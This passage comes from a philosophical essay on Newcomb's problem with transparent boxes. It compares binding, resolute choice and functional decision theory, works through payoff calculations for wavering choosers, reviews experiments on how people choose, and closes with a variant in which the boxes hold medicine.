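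She could avoid this by binding herself at the start to take the first million pieces and no more. An ordinary plan to stop at a million would not be enough, because after the millionth piece she could revise it and would have a good reason to. Arntzenius and his co-authors, who favour CDT, say such people suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Carl can say the same about himself when he finds the big box empty.

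Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two things binding might mean. A person might have extra options, each of which takes her straight to the outcome that some plan would have led to, or she might have extra willpower, so that she always carries out her plans. He argues that Arntzenius et al. must mean extra options, because willpower alone does nothing for a strict follower of CDT or EDT. If she planned to do something her theory forbids and then did it, she would no longer be following the theory.

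This distinction helps explain why the toxin puzzle is so difficult. Under the lawyer's reading of the contract, willpower is the only option left. A human with enough willpower might manage, but she would have to stop choosing in the way Kavka considers rational.

A causalist and an evidentialist would both bind themselves to one-box if they could do so before the predictor makes its forecast, but Meacham shows that they differ afterward. The evidentialist still has a reason to bind herself as long as she hasn't seen what is in the boxes. The causalist doesn't, because he can't influence a forecast that already exists, and if it was made before he was born, he never had a reason. Even the evidentialist has no reason to bind herself if her first beliefs include what is in the boxes, since one-boxing would never have been evidence to her that the million was there.

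Some defenders of standard decision theory hold that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for people who can't bind themselves. Meacham rejects this defence, comparing it to an earlier one that relied on people being able to choose at random. Schwarz has defended the view that an ideally rational agent would be able to randomise, and he has some sympathy for the idea that she would also be able to bind herself, but this would be little help to a human who lacks these abilities.

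A person who first hears of the game when both boxes are open needs to have bound herself already. According to Schwarz, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn recommends that we all turn ourselves into people who one-box in any Newcomb problem, even if we never expect to meet one. Schwarz insists that a person who had done so would carry out her plan blindly, like an automaton, rather than *decide* to one-box. He thinks that nobody can rationally decide to one-box, but that a rational person might end up one-boxing because of an earlier decision.

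Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, from his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, gives the person a larger part in the final choice. A resolute chooser adopts a plan because it is the best one available and later acts on it because she adopted it, even though she knows she could still take the thousand. Greene quotes McClennen's description of his book as a brief for "rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability".

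A resolute chooser can intend to drink the toxin because she expects her plan to still matter to her tomorrow afternoon. Kavka says that promising oneself to drink could work for those strange people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise, but he stipulates that his chooser isn't one of them. He treats such resolve as an unusual preference, whereas McClennen treats it as part of being rational. Gauthier, who thinks it can be rational to keep an agreement at some disadvantage to oneself, would side with McClennen as long as the whole plan leaves the chooser better off.

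FDT's supporters say that Fiona needs neither a binding device nor an earlier plan. Schwarz describes how one can get from Spohn's position to theirs. If we should become people who blindly do whatever successful choosers are disposed to do, we might as well choose those acts deliberately, for the reason that successful choosers are disposed to do them. The accounts then differ in what happens to someone who sees two full boxes, depending on when she first heard about the game:

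| How she keeps to the policy | She heard before the prediction | She first hears when both boxes are open |
|---|---|---|
| Binding once she hears of the game | One-boxes without deciding | Takes both |
| Binding in advance for all such games | One-boxes without deciding | One-boxes without deciding |
| Resolute choice | One-boxes because she planned to | Takes both, since she has no plan to keep |
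| FDT | Decides to one-box | Decides to one-box |

(The first and third rows assume that she otherwise follows CDT or EDT.)

FDT does best in the table, but only for people who will still reason as Fiona does when the money is in front of them. A person could accept FDT at her desk and then find Carl's argument more convincing at the boxes. Fiona doesn't need a commitment, but that doesn't settle this person's worry, because she doubts that she will reason like Fiona.

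### A deposit of $1,001

If she has some warning and doubts her resolve, she can bind herself cheaply. Before she sees the boxes, she puts $1,001 in escrow, on terms that return it only if she one-boxes. If both boxes are full, she then gets $1,000,000 by leaving the small box, or $1,001,000 − $1,001 = $999,999 by taking both. One-boxing is now better by a dollar, so even Carl will do it. The predictor can foresee this and fill the big box.

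Under these contract terms, she would lose the deposit for taking the thousand even when the big box is empty, so she would leave it and get nothing. Leaving it has no benefit under the standard filling rule, so the escrow agent should keep the deposit only if she takes both boxes when both are full. With a 99% accurate predictor, this change is worth $10 a game on average.

Now suppose the agent charges a $50 fee. A chooser who doesn't think about how she will reason later, whom decision theorists call myopic, might refuse to pay. She reasons that leaving the small box gets her a million with or without the deposit. A sophisticated chooser thinks ahead. She knows that without the deposit she will take both boxes, and that the predictor knows it too. Against a 99% predictor the deposit raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010, so she should be glad to pay. McClennen's resolute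 chooser also thinks ahead, but she doesn't expect to take both boxes, so she can save the $50, and so can Fiona.

For humans, the fee might be worth paying. A deposit of $1,001 makes one-boxing only a dollar better, which is enough for Carl but perhaps not for someone who finds it painful to leave cash on a table. She could deposit $10,000 instead, at no extra cost if she kept to the plan. Kavka's billionaire wouldn't allow such an arrangement, and the traditional predictor gives no warning, so escrow shows how useful binding is but not that people can keep to the policy unaided.

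### The cost of wavering

Most people who tried to follow the policy would be neither Fiona nor Carl. They would probably leave the small box but might give in. Let *w* be the chance that someone takes both boxes on seeing both full, and suppose that the predictor can estimate this chance and fills the big box with probability 1 − *w*. If she finds the big box empty, she takes the thousand. Her expected winnings are

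(1 − *w*)(M + *w*K) + *w*K = M − *w*(M − 2K) − *w*²K

The first term on the left covers the games where she finds the big box full and sometimes adds the thousand. The second covers the games where she finds it empty. If she gives in one time in ten, she expects $900,190. Her lapses bring in $90 on average, since she sees a full box in 90% of games and takes the extra thousand in a tenth of those. But they also leave the big box empty in a tenth of all games, which costs her $99,900. Close to *w* = 0, each percentage point of wavering costs nearly $10,000, or nearly ten times the thousand she could gain by giving in.

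She would do about as badly if the predictor foresaw each lapse instead of estimating her general tendency. She would then find the box empty exactly when she was going to give in, and would average $900,100.

A cruder predictor might fill the big box whenever one-boxing is likelier than not. In that case, someone who gives in less than half the time always finds the box full, and her lapses are pure profit:

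| Chance of giving in | Predictor fills with probability 1 − *w* | Predictor fills if *w* is below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1% | $990,020 | $1,000,010 |
| 10% | $900,190 | $1,000,100 |
| 49% | $510,740 | $1,000,490 |
| 51% | $490,760 | $1,000 |
| 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The best policy against the cruder predictor is to give in as often as possible while staying just under half the time. This gains her at most about $500, and if she misjudges herself and goes over half, she loses nearly a million. Giving in 49% of the time is worthwhile only if the risk of going over is less than about 1 in 2,000. She had also better not use a coin or a weighted die to decide when to give in, because a predictor of Nozick's kind leaves the big box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random.

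People who judge character often resemble the cruder predictor in having to make a yes-or-no decision. The driver in the desert either gives the traveller a lift or leaves her there. But he can't measure her resolve exactly, so a traveller with a 40% chance of refusing to pay is more likely to put him off than one with a 1% chance, and each extra point of wavering lowers her chance of a lift a little. With the boxes, a small chance of taking both leaves the chooser worse off if each percentage point of it lowers her chance of a full box by more than about a thousandth of a percentage point, so wavering would benefit her only if the judge were very insensitive to it.

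So an imperfect one-boxer has good reason to become steadier, but she can benefit from the policy without being perfect. Someone who gives in half the time still averages $500,750 against the first predictor, far more than a committed two-boxer. The woman with the apple has no room for error. Arntzenius and his co-authors credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with the point that if she had even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others, she would almost certainly take infinitely many.

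### Whether other people can tell

Steadiness is useful only if the predictor can detect it, and Kavka's perfect scanner doesn't exist. Wapner (2024) considers a version of the toxin puzzle in which the billionaire asks the person what she intends and checks her answer with a fallible lie detector. He says that the accuracy of current methods, which include polygraphs, brain imaging and voice analysis, is hard to determine, but that estimates range from 70% to 80% for recognising both true and false statements.

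Even that would make an honest intention valuable. If the detector is right 70% of the time, someone who intends to drink and says so has a 70% chance of the million, while someone who only pretends has a 30% chance. The intention is worth $400,000, or $600,000 if the detector is right 80% of the time. Most people would accept a day's illness for either sum. But the detector may be tracking nervousness, so it could misjudge both calm liars and anxious people who are telling the truth. A person who wanted the million might then do better to practise staying calm than to try to form the intention.

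*Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* describes an attempt to act as the predictor. The experimenters tracked participants' mouse movements as the participants read about the task and then as they chose. The experimenters could predict 73% of the choices before the participants made them. They also think the movements revealed indecision, which a predictor would need to detect to estimate *w*.

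That figure is difficult to interpret without knowing how many participants one-boxed. If three-quarters of them did, someone who predicted one-boxing for everybody would have been right 75% of the time without using the mouse movements. Such a predictor would also fill the big box for everybody, so nobody would gain by being a one-boxer. If mouse movements did allow a predictor to identify people in each group correctly 73% of the time, one-boxing with transparent boxes would earn $459,270 more on average, provided that someone who changed her policy would also move the mouse differently.

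### How people choose

Nearly all the evidence about what people say they would do in Newcomb's problem comes from versions where they can't see the million. Nozick reported in 1969, without giving numbers, that his friends and students divided almost evenly and that each half thought the other was being silly (*Newcomb's Problem*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* (Greene, Latham and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier studies and adds two new ones. MacCrimmon and Larson ran the first controlled study in 1979, with only 19 people. In 1992 Shafir and Tversky made the predictor a computer program that worked from a database of earlier choices, to make participants less inclined to think their choice could affect the past. Greene and colleagues also give a larger count of Gardner's readers than the 148 mentioned earlier.

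| Who chose | Number of people | One-boxed |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner's readers, 1974 | 652 | 483 (74%) |
| MacCrimmon and Larson's participants, 1979 | 19 | 17 (89%) |
| Shafir and Tversky's participants, 1992 | 40 | 26 (65%) |
| Greene and colleagues, first experiment | 99 | 84 (85%) |
| Greene and colleagues, second experiment | 92 | 31 (34%) |

The last two rows are the most informative, because the experiments were nearly identical. In both, a game-show host offers the contestant $1,000. If a machine predicted that she would refuse it, $1,000,000 is already in her bank account, which she isn't allowed to check. The second experiment added a sentence explaining that the machine relies on information it collected before the show, tested participants on all four possible outcomes instead of only the two where the machine is right, and used a different recruitment website.

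These changes turned a large majority for one-boxing into a two-to-one majority against it. Greene and colleagues think the extra questions mattered most, because they made people notice that the million is either there or not, whatever they choose. They suspect that many one-boxers tacitly treat a very strong correlation as causal. The experiments can't separate the effects of the three changes. In each one, the researchers excluded about 71% of recruits, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks, and all the choices were hypothetical. But the results are a good reason not to call people natural one-boxers.

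In the same experiments, participants also imagined waking up the next morning with no memory of their choice, and said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. Carl would hope to learn that he had refused the thousand, since he would then almost certainly be a millionaire. But in the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers said they would rather learn that they had taken it. People who wouldn't see refusing the thousand as good news are unlikely to want an escrow agent to bind them to it.

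Poll results vary just as much. A reader of *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* noticed that the largest samples came closest to an even split, while two surveys of LessWrong users found very large majorities for one-boxing. The reader also says that their own answer changes with the wording, as do the answers of most people they have asked.

No experiment or poll seems to have tested the transparent version, though researchers would only have to let the contestant check her bank account before she answers the host. If Greene and colleagues are right about why people one-box, fewer would refuse the thousand after seeing the million in their account, because they could no longer slip into thinking that refusing would put it there. That is a guess, and people who one-box to be consistent might not change their answer.

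The only direct evidence is an anecdote from the undergraduate class where Schwarz found that many one-boxers were prepared to extend their reasoning to visible boxes. He doesn't say how many students there were or how many agreed. They agreed after discussing it with a philosopher, and a few extra questions can apparently reverse a majority on this subject. They accepted that their argument *supports* one-boxing when the boxes are transparent, which is easier than leaving a thousand dollars on the table. Nobody has shown that even one person would leave real money there, or how often that person would give in and take it.

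## Lives in the second box: whether a human should keep to the policy

A chooser might feel differently about leaving the small box behind if it held something that other people needed. In an invented example, the boxes contain medicine instead of money. The small box always holds a dose that will save one patient. Under the standard filling rule, the big box holds either doses for five other patients or nothing. No patient can use another's dose, and any medicine she leaves behind will spoil. The chooser cares about every life equally and about nothing else. She sees that both boxes are full, so she can save all six patients, or save five and let one die.

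In the formulas, M is now 5 and K is 1. As with the money, if the predictor is equally accurate about both types of chooser, leaving the small box is the better policy when that accuracy is above M/(2M − K), which is now 5/9, or about 56%. If the small box would save four patients instead of one, the threshold rises to 5/6, or about 83%.

The table shows how many patients each policy saves on average, assuming the chooser takes the small box whenever the big one is empty.

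| Predictor's accuracy | Small box saves one: leave it | Small box saves one: take both | Small box saves four: leave it | Small box saves four: take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.20 | 2.00 | 4.80 | 5.00 |
| 99% | 4.96 | 1.05 | 4.99 | 4.05 |

The case for the policy grows stronger as the big box becomes more valuable relative to the small one. If the big box would save fifty patients and the small box four, the policy would save more patients on average as long as the predictor was right a little over 52% of the time. If each box would save five, even a perfect predictor would give her no reason to leave the small one.

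Only the ratio of K to M affects the threshold, so having lives at stake doesn't by itself weaken the case for the policy. If the big box would save a thousand patients and the small box one, the threshold would be the same as with a million dollars and a thousand dollars.

### Doubt about the predictor

A real person would also wonder whether the predictor exists. Suppose that, before seeing the boxes, the chooser gives credence *c* to the story that a perfect predictor fills the big box by the standard rule. Otherwise, she thinks, both boxes are full whatever she would do. If her policy is to leave the small box, she saves M patients either way. If her policy is to take both, she can expect to save

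*c*K + (1 − *c*)(M + K) = (1 − *c*)M + K

So leaving the small box is better only if *c* exceeds K/M. A credence of 0.1% was enough with the money, but with the medicine she needs more than 20% if the small box would save one patient and more than 80% if it would save four.

Once she sees that the big box is full, how much she should believe the story depends on what she would do. If she is certain to leave the small box, she expected a full box whether or not the story was true, so her credence stays at *c*. If she is certain to take both, a perfect predictor would have left the big box empty, so the story must be false.

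Most people would be somewhere in between. Suppose her credence was 90% and she thought there was a 40% chance that she would leave the small box. The full box lowers her credence to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.10), or about 78%. That is below the 80% she needs in the four-patient version, so she might conclude that she should take both. But then she would be counting the same thing twice, because the formula already allows for the fact that people who take both are less likely to find the big box full. If she is choosing by policy, she should compare K/M with the credence she had beforehand. (Carl, who follows CDT, takes both whatever his credence.)

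A full box can also make the story more believable. Perhaps she had mostly suspected a hoax, in which the big box is always empty. Let *f* be her prior credence that the box is full regardless of what she would do. Her policy makes no difference in a hoax, so the condition for leaving the small box becomes

*c*/(*c* + *f*) > K/M

The left-hand side is a committed one-boxer's credence in the predictor after she sees the full box. If she started with 10% credence in the predictor, 1% in a box that is always full and 89% in a hoax, her credence in the predictor would now be 91%, and she should keep to the policy even if the small box would save four patients. If she started with 10% each for the predictor and the always-full box, her credence in the predictor would now be 50%, which is high enough to keep to the policy if the small box would save one patient but not if it would save four.

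Few people who saw a full box of medicine would be 80% sure that a perfect predictor of human choices had filled it, rather than someone who simply wanted to save five patients. So in the four-patient version, a real person's doubts are probably reason enough to take both boxes, even by Fiona's standards.

### Whether all nine could live

But in the example as described, the chooser has no such doubts. Carl would tell her that she can save nine people and that leaving the small box would kill four of them for nothing.

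Soares denies that she can save nine if the predictor has reasoned correctly about her. In notes he sent to Carlsmith about *Can you control the past?*, he argues that one can divide any such problem into cases. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the predictor reasons correctly and a 5% chance that it makes a mistake and in effect tosses a coin, so that it is right 97.5% of the time. Everyone agrees that she should take both boxes if it tossed a coin. The rival theories also agree on how to weigh the two cases, so they must disagree about what she should do if the predictor reasoned correctly.

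In that case, Soares says, taking both full boxes would contradict the description of the problem. He compares it to telling someone that she can have a cookie or a bump on the head, and that she is going to choose the bump. The cookie sounds better, but if she reached for it, the description would be false, and nobody has told her what she would get then. With the boxes, she does know, because under the filling rule the big box is empty if she would take both. So when the predictor has reasoned correctly, her real options are to save five people or four.

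Soares adds that nobody can find a traveller who cheated the driver in Parfit's story after he had read her correctly and taken her to town. That's true only by definition, since the driver must have misread anyone who cheated him. It doesn't show that a traveller in town is unable to keep her money.

Carlsmith makes a similar point in his replies. Someone who sees a full box might say that taking both would make the predictor wrong about her, so she would lose nothing. Soares answers that she doesn't control whether the predictor reasoned well, and that she is treating an impossible outcome as if it were merely unlikely. Carlsmith was still unsure after this answer. He also suggests that a critic could call it false that the box would have been empty, and might think a false belief about what would happen is worse than an odd view of what is rational. Soares accepts that this would be a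 fair objection to his position, but thinks it unfair to accuse him of turning down a guaranteed gain.

A mistake here is more serious when the box holds medicine instead of money. If Soares is right, the chooser could never have saved everyone, and her policy saved the larger group. If he is wrong, four people die next to medicine that would have cured them, because she misunderstood what would have happened if she had taken it.

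Carlsmith is happy to one-box when both boxes are transparent and to pay the driver. He finds Guaranteed Payoffs attractive but doesn't think it settles the matter, and he suspects that much of the remaining dispute is about whether to call these choices "rational". He also thinks that people who one-box only when they can't see inside are in an awkward position. To illustrate, he imagines a chooser whose long-dead great-grandfather was the predictor and left the two boxes in the attic. She takes the big box downstairs, opens it and finds the million, but she can still go back upstairs for the small one.

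The usual description of the problem avoids this by making the choice final. If it isn't final, anyone who would go back for the thousand after finding the million will probably find the big box empty. In the medical version, she would be standing downstairs with doses for five patients, knowing that doses for four more are in the attic, and she would need a strong reason not to go back for them.

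### Loyalty and reliability

She could defend leaving the small box by saying that all nine patients would have asked her to commit to it before the forecast, when none of them knew which box would hold their dose. With a perfect predictor, each would have had five chances in nine of living if she was someone who would leave the small box, and four in nine if she would take both.

But after she finds both boxes full, she can save four more people without harming anyone. Even if she had promised the five patients that she would leave the small box, they would lose nothing by releasing her from the promise. The traveller's driver, by contrast, loses $1,000 if the traveller doesn't pay. So the patients' interests no longer give her a reason to keep to the policy, and she needs a different reason.

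Schmied suggests keeping to the policy out of loyalty to the past self who made what he calls the "great commitment", to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He imagines a man who has made this commitment and later faces the bomb. The man cries and reaches for the safe box, but he can't bring himself to betray the person he was.

One of Schmied's readers sets a limit on such loyalty. This reader would give up a few hundred dollars, or even a larger sum, because a past self would have wanted it, but would not burn to death, and accepts that this limit will sometimes lead to worse results. With the medicine, though, the chooser's loyalty would mostly harm four other people. We may admire someone who suffers to keep her word to herself, but letting strangers die for it is much less admirable. The chooser could still fairly say that she made the commitment to save lives,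 not to feel proud of herself.

Her reputation could be a better reason to leave the small box. Suppose she will play again with new patients, and later predictors will learn what she did today. Taking both boxes now saves K extra people, but may save M − K fewer people in every later game. A single later game is enough to make leaving the small box worthwhile in the one-patient version, but the four-patient version would take more than four later games. Carl would accept this argument too, because her act now would cause the later predictors to leave their boxes empty.

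Carlsmith thinks of keeping commitments as a skill. A traveller who had it would not need to bind herself to pay. He also recognises that this skill can be dangerous. In one of his examples, aliens want to enslave humanity but need the world intact. Someone has a button that would destroy the world, and the aliens will stay away if they expect that person to press it when they invade. They expect the person not to press it, so they invade. Pressing the button now would kill everyone, which Carlsmith thinks is worse than slavery.

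The aliens' arrival means the policy has failed, as the bomb does in MacAskill's case, whereas the five doses suggest that the chooser's policy has worked. But neither the chooser nor the person with the button can gain anything more by keeping to a policy, apart from any effect on later predictors.

Another of Schmied's readers worries about locking in a bad commitment, since people seem to manage well enough without extreme ones. Schmied replies that the great commitment is deliberately vague, so if it turned out to require something crazy, she could decide that she had never meant that. The vagueness makes the commitment safer but less useful. If she would reinterpret it whenever four lives were at stake, a good predictor would foresee this and leave the big box empty.

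### A commitment she never made

As Schwarz says, if she had bound herself beforehand, she would have nothing left to decide at the boxes. But suppose she first hears of the game when both boxes are open. Then she has made no commitment to keep, though she would have made one if someone had explained the rules earlier.

In the discussion of Bomb where Demski defended judging policies in advance, one commenter suggested that someone who has made no earlier commitment could adopt UDT on seeing the bomb and count only the versions of her who are in the same position. Under UDT, she would then take the safe box. By the same reasoning, our chooser could commit now to leaving the small box in future games and still save all nine patients today. Dai had no objection in principle, but he thought people might reasonably want much longer to think before committing, and probably couldn't make the commitment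 binding anyway.

Philosophers have discussed a similar question about consent. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, considers a doctor who gives an unconscious patient a blood transfusion because she would have agreed to it if awake. One objection to this justification is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect unless someone uses it. Another is that the patient's reasons for agreeing, such as wanting to live, justify the transfusion on their own, so her hypothetical consent adds nothing.

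Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can still matter sometimes. His test is to ask why actual consent matters and whether hypothetical consent would meet the same concern. He compares two unconscious patients who would both have refused a blood transfusion, one because of her religion and the other because he is afraid of needles. He thinks it is worse to override her refusal, because it comes from commitments central to who she is.

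We can apply his test to the boxes. Actual commitments matter partly because other people rely on them, and nobody has relied on a promise the chooser never made. They also matter because breaking one can feel like a betrayal of oneself. If she has always tried to live by such policies, leaving the small box might express something as important to her as the patient's religion, though that is still a weak reason to let four people die. If she would have committed only to get the big box filled, she no longer has even that reason, because the big box is already full. By contrast, the unconscious patient's wish to live is still a reason for the transfusion when the doctor gives it.

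A rule that we should keep every commitment we would have made also leads to absurd results. In an essay on Gauthier, Carlsmith imagines an eccentric called Ed who offers someone ten million dollars to press a button that will make her tear out a handful of her hair whenever she hears an enthusiastic "Eureka!" in the next four hours. Pressing the button makes sense, but that doesn't mean someone who turned Ed down, or who never met him, should start tearing out her hair.

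The boxes differ from Ed's button in that the predictor considered what the chooser would do with two full boxes, and the five doses are probably there because of what it expected. What the person who never met Ed would do on hearing "Eureka!" has not led anyone to give her anything. A sensible rule might therefore count only the commitments that would have made a difference in the chooser's actual situation, which is close to FDT. But then her reason comes from the link between her decision and the forecast, and the imagined commitment adds nothing to it, as the second objection to hypothetical consent would suggest. Whether she has a reason to leave the four doses behind depends, again, on whether Soares is right about what would have happened.

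She also has to decide when she would have made the commitment. A puzzle's description includes what the chooser believed before the forecast. In real life, someone who first hears the rules at the open boxes learns the rules and the contents together, so she has to imagine a person who knows the rules but not the contents. Carlsmith asks how far back this person should be. Many people held religious beliefs as children that they now reject, and wouldn't want to be bound by what they would have promised then. A person who imagined choosing before she was born might even decide that stranded travellers should refuse the driver's lift, because this would discourage their younger selves from going into the desert.

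Meacham describes a theory of this kind, which he calls cohesive decision theory. People should do what they would have bound themselves to do, according to this theory, judged by their first beliefs or perhaps by the beliefs a person should have with no evidence. They need not have made any actual plan or commitment. But he admits the theory has odd results of its own. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to drink if she goes. She would have bound herself to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go.

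Yudkowsky told Schmied that a causalist who makes the great commitment does not become a follower of FDT. If the predictor examined the chooser last year and she made the commitment only this morning, it came too late to give her a reason to leave the small box, but FDT still gives her one. Schmied replies that nobody has predicted our earlier selves closely enough for this to matter. That is probably true of his readers, but someone standing in front of two full boxes has been predicted that closely.

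### Other people's lives and one's own money

A self-interested chooser who keeps to a mistaken policy wastes only her own money, which she may do if she likes, but an altruist who does the same lets other people die. This difference affects what the altruist should do if she isn't sure which theory is right.

One of Schmied's readers finds it easy to one-box even if two-boxing might be correct, because she has so little to lose. Let *r* be her credence that she should choose by policy, and suppose that the predictor is perfect. Leaving the small box is better by M − K if she should choose by policy, and worse by K if she should choose by act. By this reasoning, she should leave it only if *r* is greater than K/M, the same fraction as before. A credence just over 0.1% in the policy view is enough to justify leaving the thousand dollars, but she would need to be more than 80% confident in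 it to justify leaving the medicine for four patients. Her uncertainty about decision theory therefore supports taking both boxes in the medicine version.

The same fraction applies if she thinks she might be the predictor's simulation. An altruist would care about the real patients even if she were simulated, so the objection that a simulation has nothing to gain doesn't apply to her. But if she thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, that possibility gives her enough reason to leave one patient's dose but not enough to leave four.

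Altruism can also favour leaving the small box. MacAskill and colleagues (2021) argue in *The evidentialist's wager* that people unsure whether to follow EDT or CDT should hedge, giving more weight to the theory under which more is at stake. They argue that an altruist has more at stake under EDT when other people decide as she does, because her choice is evidence about what all of them will do.

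This changes what Eve should do with two full boxes. Suppose that a hundred other people are sure to choose as she does, and that each faces a four-patient version of the game that she can't see. She learns nothing new about her own big box from her choice, but she does learn about theirs. If she leaves her small box, she will conclude that their big boxes are full and that each of them will save five patients instead of four. That would mean a hundred more lives saved elsewhere and four fewer here, so an altruistic Eve leaves the small box. Someone who hedges between EDT and CDT should leave it too if her credence in EDT is above 4%.

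It's doubtful that so many people would choose as she does. Carlsmith, following Demski, warns that the more someone relies on unusual decision theory, the less her choices reveal about people who don't. In the four-patient version, Eve would need more than four others whose choices matched hers perfectly, and even more if they matched imperfectly. A selfish Eve would take both boxes no matter how many such people there were, because she wouldn't care how they did.
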